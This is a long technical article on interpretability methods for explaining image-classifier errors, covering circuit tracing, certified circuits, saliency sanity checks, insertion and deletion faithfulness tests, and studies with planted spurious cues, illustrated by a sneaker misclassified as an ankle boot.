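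In one published circuit, the researchers found an error term among the nodes contributing to a feature that responds to the left side of objects. They selected autoencoders that left less than 15% of the activations' variance unexplained, averaged over many pictures. The unexplained share could be larger for an unusual picture, which a network is also more likely to misclassify.

### Graffiti on freight cars

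The researchers tested the model on seven ImageNet classes known to have spurious cues, which are things that often appear with a class in the training pictures but aren't part of it. For "freight car", features for graffiti, containers and wheels fed into the main freight car feature in a circuit from one picture.

They then removed one spurious feature for each class and tested whether the network could tell pictures of the class from pictures that contained only that feature, such as graffiti with no freight car. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training pictures of a class reached an AUC of 0.917.

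Removing the features made the model less likely to classify graffiti as a freight car, which is good evidence that they mattered. It is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown causes, because the researchers chose pictures containing cues that earlier work had already identified, then looked for the matching features.

The simplifications also limit what the graph can show. Averaging over positions would hide whether the high-top's eyelet feature was active at the ankle or near the toe, and skipping attention would hide which heads combined the information. The researchers acknowledge that their model captures the roles of attention and the MLPs only indirectly, through gradients.

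### Why did the model count five fingers?

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the positions separate and traces features through the MLPs of Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google that answers questions about pictures. A vision transformer turns the picture into 256 vectors, which a language model then processes together with the words of the question.

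They replaced each MLP in the language model with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, whereas a transcoder learns to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input, using only a few active features. Its error term is the difference between the two outputs:

*e*(*x*) = MLP(*x*) − transcoder(*x*)

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes include the input vectors, active features, error terms and possible outputs. To calculate the links, Yang and colleagues fix the attention proportions and other non-linear steps at the values they had for one picture and question. The rest of the calculation is then linear, so the effect of one feature on another is

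effect(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s*, *t*)

where *a*ₛ is the first feature's activation and *w*(*s*, *t*) is the combined weight of all the routes between them. The effects reaching a feature add up to its input, much as the contributions in the footwear table add up to the margin. Fixing the attention makes this possible, but it also means that the graph can't explain why a head attended to one part of the picture instead of another.

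In one case Yang and colleagues examined, the model made an actual error, answering "5" when shown a hand with six fingers. The graph contained a direct route from the picture to that answer, through a visual feature that combined hands with the number five. They found no feature for six objects, and the logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. The model apparently recognised a hand and gave the usual number of fingers without counting them.

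Yang and colleagues suspect that the vision transformer failed to represent the sixth finger clearly, but they acknowledge that the language model may have ignored it instead. Their graph can't show which happened, because it begins with the vectors that the vision transformer produces. An earlier error would appear in it only as an unhelpful input. To trace the error further, an investigator would need a second graph for the vision transformer.

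In the intervention they describe in most detail, they suppressed features for Mars and activated features for Earth, and the later features and the final answer changed accordingly. They judged the results of their interventions by inspection, and they ran them on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the original model might have responded differently. The method is also slow. One graph took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and working out what each of about 1,000 features responded to took another 20 hours of processor time. People then grouped the features by hand.

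### Would other pictures give the same circuit?

Because Vi-CD's circuits differ from one another, it is unclear which parts would remain if different pictures were chosen. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides a mathematical guarantee for some of these parts. Its procedure works with any method that turns a set of pictures into a list of components or connections.

The certification procedure takes the pictures for a class, 50 in the vision experiments, and deletes each with a probability of 0.6, leaving about 20. It runs the circuit search on the remaining pictures and repeats this with 1,000 random selections. The certified circuit includes components that appear in almost all the resulting circuits and excludes those that almost never appear. For components in between, the procedure makes no decision and omits them too. With a threshold τ of 0.95, it includes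 a component only if the true frequency is above 95%, allowing for sampling error.

The guarantee covers *r* changes to the set, where each change adds, removes or replaces a picture:

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

Here *p* is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, the ratio is 1.17, so *r* is 1.

Changing one picture can affect a search only if that picture survives deletion, which happens 40% of the time. A component's frequency can therefore fall by at most 40 points, from above 95% to above 55%, so most searches would still include it. The proof doesn't guarantee that the component would pass the 95% threshold again on the changed set. With two changed pictures, at least one survives 64% of the time, so even the majority is no longer certain.

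A guarantee against changing one picture in 50 is modest. Deleting a larger share of the pictures strengthens the guarantee but leaves fewer for each search. In experiments with a language model and 100 examples per task, Anani and colleagues obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes.

They also tested whether certification improved the circuits. They report results for a vision transformer, but their main vision figures come from ResNet-101, a convolutional network. In ResNet-101, certified circuits recognised pictures of their own class 95% of the time using about a third of the channels, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits using 70% of the channels. For "digital watch", the channels that certification dropped mostly responded to things such as hands and wrists, while those it kept responded to watch faces and dials.

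The full network recognised only 78% of the same pictures. On a set of photographs chosen because they fool standard classifiers, it recognised 7% and the certified circuits 94%. This higher accuracy is a problem for someone tracing a mistake, because a circuit that classifies the high-top correctly has lost whatever made the network misclassify it. Part of the gain may come from switching off channels that support rival classes, which would raise accuracy on pictures of one class.

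A channel can also be stable without being relevant. If nearly every picture of a freight car contained graffiti, nearly every random selection of those pictures would too, and certification could keep a graffiti channel because it removes only cues whose importance depends on a few pictures.

For the high-top, the procedure would need a group of similar misclassified shoes, since deleting pictures from a set of one leaves either the same picture or none. It would also need many searches. Anani and colleagues ran 1,000 searches in about 2.4 times the time of one by scoring each picture once and reusing the scores. That shortcut probably wouldn't work with Vi-CD, where each decision about a connection depends on the ones before it.

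## Does the trace match what the network computes?

A trace of the high-top might run from the canvas above the ankle, through channels for eyelets and vertical edges, to the shaft feature and the label "ankle boot". The trace is faithful if the network reached the label that way. A person can't judge this by looking, because a tall shaft would be a sensible reason for the mistake whether or not the network used it. *EvalAttAI* (2023) observes that researchers had not agreed on the best way to measure faithfulness. The available tests range widely in strength, from checking a sum to removing a feature from the network and comparing the effect with that of removing other features of the same size.

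### Do the scores add up?

Some methods produce scores that should add up to a known total. For integrated gradients, that total is the difference between the picture's margin and the reference picture's margin. If the scores don't add up to it, the program has probably sampled too few points between the two pictures, or it contains a bug.

A correct total is weak evidence that the individual contributions are correct. The high-top's four contributions of +3.40, −2.40, −0.60 and +0.56 add up to a margin of 0.96, but so would +0.96 for the toe cap and zero for the other three. In the last layer, an investigator can check each contribution exactly. In earlier layers, the effect of one channel often depends on the activations of others, so there may be no single correct way to divide the margin among them.

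### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the last layer down or in a single layer, and compared the maps before and after. If a map barely changes, it can't help explain a mistake that the trained weights produced. As a warning, they showed that some attribution maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a network.

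"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether the maps change when a network's weights are replaced with random ones, using several networks, including one trained on Fashion-MNIST. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed when the weights did. Maps from guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards but sets its negative values to zero at each non-linear step, stayed the same however many layers had random weights.

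On an ImageNet network, integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the signs of the scores had changed. When the comparison included the signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An investigator might recognise the shoe in such a map and trust it, although its evidence for and against "ankle boot" would be arbitrary. Black backgrounds, like those in Fashion-MNIST, add to this risk because they always score zero against a black reference, which makes the shoe stand out.

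*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that if a picture contains little besides a single centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. A method that produces similar maps for the two networks would then fail the check because of the pictures used rather than a fault in the method.

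Yona and Greenfeld built pictures containing two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but both objects when applied to a network with random weights. It had failed the original test but passed this version. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

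Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, maps score higher on the test the more they change, so a method that produced new random noise each time would score very well. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain stretch of water, later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the water blank both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, even the logits remained correlated with the originals after the researchers randomised one layer, because skip connections carry activations around it.

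Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test that replaced parts of the picture with a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the randomisation results. Passing the randomisation test shows that a method's maps depend on the weights, but not that they mark the right region. The test also assesses a method in general, so it can't confirm the map for one particular shoe.

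### Insertion and deletion curves

Occlusion tests check a map against the network's behaviour. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes the two standard versions. Deletion removes the pixels with the highest scores first and records how quickly the probability of the chosen class falls. Insertion starts from a blank picture, adds the pixels in the same order and records how quickly the probability rises. A good map gives a small area under the probability curve for deletion and a large one for insertion.

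To explain a confusion, the curve should follow the margin, since the probability of "ankle boot" could also fall because the network now prefers "sandal". In the footwear example, the area above the ankle contributes +3.18 to the margin, the instep +0.31 and the toe −2.53. If deleting a region removes exactly its contribution, two opposite rankings give these results:

| Order of deletion | Full picture | One region gone | Two gone | All gone | Area under curve |
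|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle, instep, toe | 0.96 | −2.22 | −2.53 | 0 | −1.42 |
| Toe, instep, ankle | 0.96 | 3.49 | 3.18 | 0 | 2.38 |

The first order is correct, and it has the lower area. Inserting the regions in that order takes the margin from 0 to 3.18, 3.49 and finally 0.96, which gives an area of 2.38. The correct order's two areas, −1.42 for deletion and 2.38 for insertion, sum to the original margin of 0.96. This always happens when the regions' effects are additive, and the insertion test then adds no information beyond the deletion test. In a real network the regions interact, so the two tests can disagree.

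*Learn to Rank* then trains an attribution method on a smoothed version of these two scores. The resulting maps may be useful, but a high score is less convincing when the method was trained to maximise it.

### What should replace the missing part?

Removing a value from a network's calculation means replacing it with another. Setting the high-top's shaft activation of 2.0 to zero lowers the margin to −2.44. Suppose the average shaft activation across sneakers is 0.4. Using that value instead lowers the activation by 1.6 and the margin by 1.6 × 1.7 = 2.72, to −1.76.

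Both replacements change the label to "sneaker", as would any value below about 1.44. But if the investigator used the average across all footwear, and boots had raised that average to 1.5, the margin would be 0.11 and the test would suggest that the shaft didn't decide the label. Using zero tests what the network would do if it detected no shaft, while using the sneaker average tests what it would do if this shoe had the shaft of an ordinary sneaker. The sneaker average is better for explaining why a sneaker looked like a boot. Activation patching avoids averages by taking the replacement from a matching picture.

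The same problem affects pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They replaced pixels with noise, a single value, shuffled pieces of the same picture and other fills. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a fill that suits it.

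Picard and colleagues prove that the best-scoring method can depend on how the test changes the pixels, even in a linear model, which only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that one pixel has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 3, and another has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1. They contribute 0.3 and 0.9 to the output. Setting the second pixel to zero therefore has the larger effect, but adding the same amount of noise to each changes the output three times as much through the first. When the test sets pixels to zero, the best-scoring methods include occlusion and integrated gradients, which measure contributions. When it adds random noise, plain gradients score best, because they measure sensitivity. Both kinds of map can be accurate.

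Insertion ranked the methods more consistently than deletion across 11 fills, but the reason is worrying. The insertion test starts from a picture made entirely of fill, and about 80% of the score accumulates while the picture is still very unlike a normal one. Methods that quickly restore a normal-looking picture therefore do well, whatever the fill. In the deletion test, most of the score accumulates while the picture is still fairly normal.

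### Pictures unlike any in training

If a network was never trained on half-erased shoes, the margin may fall because of the fill rather than the missing pixels. Binder and colleagues used blur partly to keep their pictures closer to ordinary ones.

Picard and colleagues used the drop in the logits to estimate how much information each fill removed, and the picture's distance from ordinary pictures in the network's activations to estimate how unusual it had become. The fills that removed the most information also produced the most unusual pictures. With most fills, the network made confident predictions even about pictures that contained nothing but fill. An investigator can check for this by recording the margin on a picture made entirely of the chosen fill. If the margin strongly favours "ankle boot", inserting more of the fill could add evidence for the error.

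Inpainting, which Vi-CD uses to remove objects, didn't eliminate the trade-off in Picard and colleagues' tests either. With a high-top, for example, an inpainting model might respond to laces running upwards by drawing another tall shaft, so the edit would remove nothing. If it drew a low collar and a bare ankle instead, the picture would look natural, but the edit would have added skin as well as removing canvas.

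Retraining-based tests remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training pictures, train a new network on what remains and check how much accuracy falls. Because the new network has learned from pictures with gaps, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. *EvalAttAI* objects that the test then evaluates the map on a different model from the one it was meant to explain. Retraining therefore shows which parts of the pictures contain useful information, but not which parts the original network used. This matters particularly for a single misclassification. If the shafts were removed, the new network might rely on toe caps and label the high-top correctly, but the old network's weights produced the error.

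Picard and colleagues propose a different fill. They synthesise a picture that brings the activations in the network's second-last layer as close to zero as possible, then use its pixels as replacements. They report that this better balances removing information with keeping the picture normal. But the fill is itself a feature visualisation, and Geirhos and colleagues found that an ordinary network processed such pictures differently from photographs through most of its layers. The fill might therefore produce near-zero activations in the second-last layer but unusual activations in earlier layers.

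### When the same evidence arrives twice

Deletion tests whether a feature is necessary for the wrong label, meaning that removing it changes the label, while insertion tests whether the feature is sufficient to produce that label without the other evidence. *DEX-AR* (2026) describes insertion as a test of whether the marked regions are enough on their own, and deletion as a test of whether removing them damages the output.

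The high-top's shaft is both necessary and sufficient. Removing it gives a margin of −2.44, and keeping it while setting the other three features to zero gives +3.40. The dark surface isn't necessary, because the margin stays positive, at +0.40, without it. But on its own it gives +0.56, so it would also pass a test of sufficiency. Any feature with a positive contribution would pass when the others are set to zero.

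*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) discusses a score that combines both properties. The score requires two runs of the network for each selection of pixels, one with only the selected pixels and one with only the rest.

Testing features one at a time can fail if the network has the same evidence twice. Suppose that the shaft activation is the larger of two earlier signals, 2.0 from eyelets and 1.9 from vertical edges:

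shaft = max(eyelets, edges)

| Signal removed | Shaft activation | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.96 | Ankle boot |
| Eyelets | 1.9 | 0.79 | Ankle boot |
| Edges | 2.0 | 0.96 | Ankle boot |
| Both | 0 | −2.44 | Sneaker |

Either signal is sufficient without the other as long as the rest of the shoe stays the same, so neither is necessary. Removing one at a time would therefore hide their role, but removing both and then restoring one would show that it can act as a backup for the other. Restoring only the edges in this way raises the margin from −2.44 to 0.79.

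The gradient credits only the eyelets, because a small change in the weaker signal, the edges, doesn't affect the maximum. Integrated gradients has the same flaw if it fades both signals in from zero. The eyelet signal stays larger throughout, so the eyelets receive the whole contribution of 3.40 and the edges receive nothing. The total is correct, but the trace omits a signal that could have produced the error by itself. Anyone who used this trace to repair the network might stop it from responding to eyelets and find that it still classified the high-top as an "ankle boot".

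Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit more evenly by averaging each signal's effect with and without the other. The eyelets add 3.40 when the edges are absent and 0.17 when they are present, which averages 1.785. The edges add 3.23 when the eyelets are absent and 0 when they are present, which averages 1.615. Together they account for the full 3.40. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to divide credit between a picture and the text of a question about it. Two signals require four settings, and each additional signal doubles the number, so twenty would require more than a million.

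### Testing the links between layers

Kim and colleagues adapted insertion and deletion to the links in their Interlayer Concept Graph. They ranked the concepts in one layer by their influence on a concept in a later layer, then deleted them in that order by setting their coefficients to zero. After each step, they ran the layers in between and recorded the closest match at any position between the resulting activations and the later concept's direction. For insertion, they added the concepts back in the same order.

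Researchers tested several ways of calculating the links in ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet validation pictures. With integrated gradients, the match fell most steeply as concepts were deleted and rose fastest as they were inserted. During insertion, the match sometimes rose above its level with all the concepts present, then returned to that level once the concepts that counted against the target were back. The high-top's margin follows the same pattern, reaching 3.49 before the toe brings it down to 0.96.

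This result supports choosing integrated gradients over the other methods. But it is an average over many links, so it doesn't show that the links in the tiger cat graph produced the label "boxer". The test also measures the match with a later concept, not the margin between two labels.

The replacement value, zero, may also have helped integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues calculated the links by gradually increasing the concept coefficients from zero, and the test also set those coefficients to zero. Picard and colleagues' proof shows that this combination is ideal in a linear model. The layers of ResNet-50 aren't linear, so the proof doesn't establish that zero helped here. Repeating the test with average coefficients instead would show how much the ranking depends on the replacement value.

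### Blurring aircraft parts and suppressing their features

Sharma's aircraft study compared a change to the picture with a change inside the network. The classifier distinguished 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy, and its last feature stage divided each picture into a 7-by-7 grid. Sharma chose eight entries with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cabin windows, from the sparse autoencoder's 8,192, and took the 50 patches that activated each one most.

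One test blurred the patch where the feature was most active, or a 3-by-3 block around it. The other set the feature to zero without changing the picture, either at that position or across the whole grid. The controls blurred random areas of the same pictures or suppressed randomly chosen features. Sharma's margin is the logit of the true class minus that of its strongest rival, so a fall in the margin means less support for the true class.

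| Change | Fall in margin | Fall with random control | Labels changed | Labels changed by control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.623 | 0.110 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur 3-by-3 block | 4.909 | 1.106 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Suppress feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress feature everywhere | 0.113 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

Blurring the areas that the features pointed to did far more damage than blurring random ones, so those areas mattered. But suppressing any of the eight features never changed a label. To exclude reconstruction errors, Sharma measured the effect of suppression against the autoencoder's reconstructed activations with no features suppressed.

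Sharma thinks the classifier probably spreads its evidence over several features and positions. If the landing gear feature disappears, others that respond to the wheels or the lower fuselage may provide enough evidence, much as the edges replace the eyelets. He suggests suppressing groups of related features in future work.

The two tests also differ greatly in size. Blurring a full 3-by-3 block affects every feature at nine of the 49 positions, whereas suppression removes a single entry. The contrast therefore shows only that a marked area can matter a great deal while the feature that led to it has little effect on its own, not that the features are meaningless. If blurring the ankle of a high-top changes the label, this doesn't confirm that channel 417 was responsible.

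The number of changed labels also depends on the size of the original margins. Since the classifier was right about most pictures, many of these patches probably came from correct predictions with large margins. Reducing such a margin by 0.113 wouldn't change the label, but the same reduction could correct an error in which the wrong class led by only 0.1.

### Random features of equal size

Sharma's random features are a weak control because a sparse autoencoder sets most of its features to zero on any given picture, so suppressing one at random usually removes nothing. A fairer test compares changes of equal size.

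Removing the dark surface's whole activation of 0.8 leaves the high-top's margin at 0.40. Removing 0.8 from the shaft's activation lowers the margin by 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36, to −0.40, and changes the label. The shaft therefore affects the margin more per unit of activation than the dark surface does, in addition to having the larger activation.

Matching the size of the control isn't always enough. In a layer with 2,048 entries, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to the one that separates "ankle boot" from "sneaker". Moving the activations along it would hardly affect the margin, so almost any active feature would look important by comparison. A better test draws its controls from other features active in the same picture and repeats the comparison many times. If 30 out of 100 equally strong features lowered the margin as much as the shaft feature did, the trace would have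 found one of many influences on the label. For a circuit, the control should contain the same number of connections, as it did when Żukowska and colleagues weakened CLIP's response to written words.

### Do the scores hold for wrong answers?

Faithfulness scores usually come from image collections that the network mostly labels correctly, but tracing a mistake requires a map that is faithful on the pictures the network gets wrong. A map's faithfulness could differ between the two kinds of picture. In a correctly labelled boot, the shaft, heel and thick sole may all support the same answer, while the high-top's shaft and toe cap support different ones.

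Yuan and colleagues report the two cases separately for models that answer questions about pictures. They rank parts of the picture, blur them in up to 20 groups and measure how likely the model is to repeat its original response. These are the average areas for their own method and for the best of seven earlier ones, which they selected separately for each score:

| Test | Method | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
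|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | Yuan and colleagues | 0.333 | 0.398 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Best earlier method | 0.377 | 0.424 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | Yuan and colleagues | 0.644 | 0.636 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | Best earlier method | 0.590 | 0.603 |

Deletion scores were somewhat worse for incorrect answers, while insertion scores hardly changed. When the researchers ranked the question's words along with the parts of the picture, their method's deletion scores were also nearly equal, at 0.171 and 0.176. On these measures, the explanations were largely as faithful for wrong answers as for right ones.

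That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the maps explained the mistakes. Yuan and colleagues score the whole response, including the model's written reasoning. If a model describes a picture correctly for several sentences and then gives the wrong answer, most of the score concerns the correct description. The curves also record only the lowest value reached so far during deletion, or the highest during insertion, so they don't show any recovery. When parts of the high-top are deleted in the correct order, the margin falls to −2.53 and then returns to 0 when the toe disappears. Such a curve would stay at −2.53 and not show the evidence for "sneaker".

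Comparable results for image classifiers are hard to find. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) presents a network that identifies tree species from photographs of bark. Across 200 test pictures, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.298, against 0.342 for a random map, and an insertion area of 0.476, against 0.354. The reported results imply that the network misclassifies about 4.5% of pictures, so a random sample of 200 would include only about nine errors. The scores therefore mainly measure how faithful Grad-CAM's maps are when the network is correct.

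*BarkNet-Lite* compares the Grad-CAM maps for the true and the wrong species in the network's 88 errors and finds that both fall on the same patch of bark. It concludes that the network relied on the right part of the image but failed to tell the species apart. An ordinary deletion curve could make such a map look faithful even though it doesn't explain why the network confused the two species. Covering the shared patch might lower both logits by the same amount, so the probability of the wrong species could fall steeply while the margin between the two species stayed the same.

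*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* scores maps under separate settings that it calls "Correct", "Cause" and "Repair". For repairs, it emphasises the peak of the insertion curve rather than the area under it. This makes sense for errors, because the right class may score highest when part of the picture is missing. If only the toe of the high-top were visible, "sneaker" would lead by 2.53, but in the full picture it trails by 0.96.

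Some of the most direct evidence on classifier errors comes from Wong et al. and Hartley et al., who tried to repair whole collections of mistakes by removing the traced feature or patch. Most of the errors remained. The feature or patch may still have contributed to those errors, but removing it wasn't enough to restore the right label.

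## Do the tools lead people to the true cause?

A trace can match the network's computation and still lead its reader to the wrong conclusion. Checking for this requires errors with a known cause. Ordinary mistakes don't have one, so researchers deliberately introduce a cause of error.

Suppose a researcher pastes a small price sticker onto every ankle boot in the training set and onto no other shoe. A network trained on these pictures will probably learn to treat the sticker as evidence for "ankle boot". To check, the researcher adds the sticker to 200 correctly labelled sneakers. If the network now labels 180 of them "ankle boot", the sticker caused those errors, and a tool that attributes them to the shaft is wrong. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) says that the network must verifiably learn a planted fault and that the altered pictures should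 look natural. Test accuracy won't reveal the network's reliance on the sticker if the boots in the test set have it too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test pictures often share the spurious cues of the training pictures.

### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately introduced four kinds of fault and tested 15 attribution methods on them. For the first, they placed every bird in the training set against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network then told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

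The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. For a second comparison, they weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the background without an animal. All 15 methods then scored at least 0.78, and the two that had scored lowest now scored highest. Most of the maps marked the planted background, but the second test was lenient because the ideal map depended partly on each method's own output.

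For the second fault, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared maps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with the picture's correct label and the other with the wrong one. The maps were very similar, with SSIM scores of 0.73 to 0.99. A network can use the same region to answer "bird" or "dog", so this similarity isn't necessarily a flaw in the maps. But it means an attribution map is unlikely to reveal that someone labelled similar high-tops as boots.

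The previous section covered the test of the third fault, partly random weights. For the fourth, the researchers gave networks pictures unlike those in their training sets. A network trained on handwritten digits produced gradient maps of Fashion-MNIST pictures that looked moderately similar to those from a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, with an SSIM of 0.70, although the rank correlation between the pixel scores was only 0.001. A map of a shoe can therefore look reasonable even if the network was not trained on shoes.

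Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures alongside each network's predicted labels and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. They firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. The network with planted backgrounds received a median rating of 2 with two kinds of map and 3 with integrated gradients, the same median that a sound network received with integrated gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some still recommended the network. The researchers acknowledge that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task they know nothing about.

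### Confirming a suspected cue and finding an unsuspected one

An investigator who suspects the price sticker can choose pictures that contain it and check whether the map for "ankle boot" highlights it. An investigator who doesn't suspect it may look only at pictures without stickers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to pictures from other classes changed the label to that class more than 85% of the time. The sticker network, at 90%, would count as faulty. In a sound network, the cue changed the label this way less than 10% of the time, whichever cue was used.

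These are the SSIM scores of four attribution methods for the hospital tag in hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of a picture.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged pictures, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged pictures, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
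| Faulty and sound networks on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can help confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, but for the blurred background the corresponding scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The second row shows a risk of false alarms, because the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. In the dog photographs, plain gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that the network relied on it, and adding and removing the tag is a better test.

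The third row represents an investigator who sees only pictures without the cue. If the two networks' maps are similar, the investigator can't detect the fault from them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal unknown cues. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so three of the methods produced noticeably different maps for the two networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. However, an investigator usually has no sound copy of the network to compare it with. Even with both sets of maps, the investigator might not guess from the differences that the cue is a hospital tag.

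The 2022 study also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, but had difficulty detecting the blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for the faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, also relied on the user. They could find tagged training pictures, but the user had to start with a tagged picture and notice what the results had in common.

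The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some of the participants had been told about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

| Shown with the predictions | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
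| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing else | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The faulty network's median rating was below 3 only among participants who knew about the cues and saw TCAV scores. Explanations also made participants who hadn't been told about the cues more cautious. Their median rating for the faulty network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, and these differences were statistically significant. But participants who saw influential training images also gave the sound network a median rating of 3, so their caution didn't help them tell the two networks apart.

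In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) observe that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They think one reason is that many tools analyse a network on a particular dataset, which may not contain whatever triggers the fault. They planted 12 faults of three types and tested whether various tools helped people discover them. Seven of the tools synthesise images instead of relying on a dataset, so they could in principle draw the price sticker even if no test picture contained one.

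### Asking people to name the cause

Asking people whether a network is fit for deployment only indirectly tests whether they have found a fault. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people rated a network as fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. In the main study, the researchers instead asked 240 people which properties of the pictures mattered to the network.

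The pictures showed two invented animals made of blocks, which differed in the position of their legs. The researchers made colour and block shape correlate with the type of animal, then measured how much the network used each property by changing one at a time. Changing the legs altered the predicted class in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1% and block shape in 3.9%. Changing the background altered the prediction in 2.6% of cases, but in no consistent direction.

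Participants saw concept explanations, counterfactual pictures or a simple grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's logit. The grid worked better than the concept explanations and about as well as the counterfactuals, although the counterfactuals helped people identify some properties more accurately. The grid is still far from perfect. *Two4Two* (2021) reports an earlier pilot with 30 people, in which 83% correctly identified the genuine difference between the animals from a simple display of examples, but only 43% and 47% found the two planted biases.

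For the high-top, the equivalent of the grid would be a page of shoes sorted by how far their "ankle boot" score exceeds their "sneaker" score. Making the page requires no interpretability tool, so it is a good baseline for judging whether a more complicated trace adds anything.

### Benchmarks with known part importance

In an ordinary error, several parts of the picture may matter to different degrees. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset for testing whether explanations rank such parts correctly. It contains 50 species of computer-generated birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The researchers can redraw any bird without one of these parts, and they included incomplete birds in the training set so that the network would have seen such pictures before. A part's true importance is how much the logit falls when the researchers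 remove it.

The benchmark's correctness score compares these amounts with the importances that an explanation assigns:

correctness = ½ + ½ · (average rank correlation between assigned and true importance)

A score of 1 means the explanation always ranks the parts correctly, and 0.5 means there is no overall relationship between its ranking and the correct one. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods and found that all of them were weak on correctness. The methods tended to find the important areas but not their relative importance. *SIC* (2025) reports scores for four networks designed to be interpretable, from 0.24 for ProtoPNet to 0.76 for BagNet. These correspond to average correlations of −0.52 and 0.52, so ProtoPNet's explanations tended to rank the parts in the wrong order.

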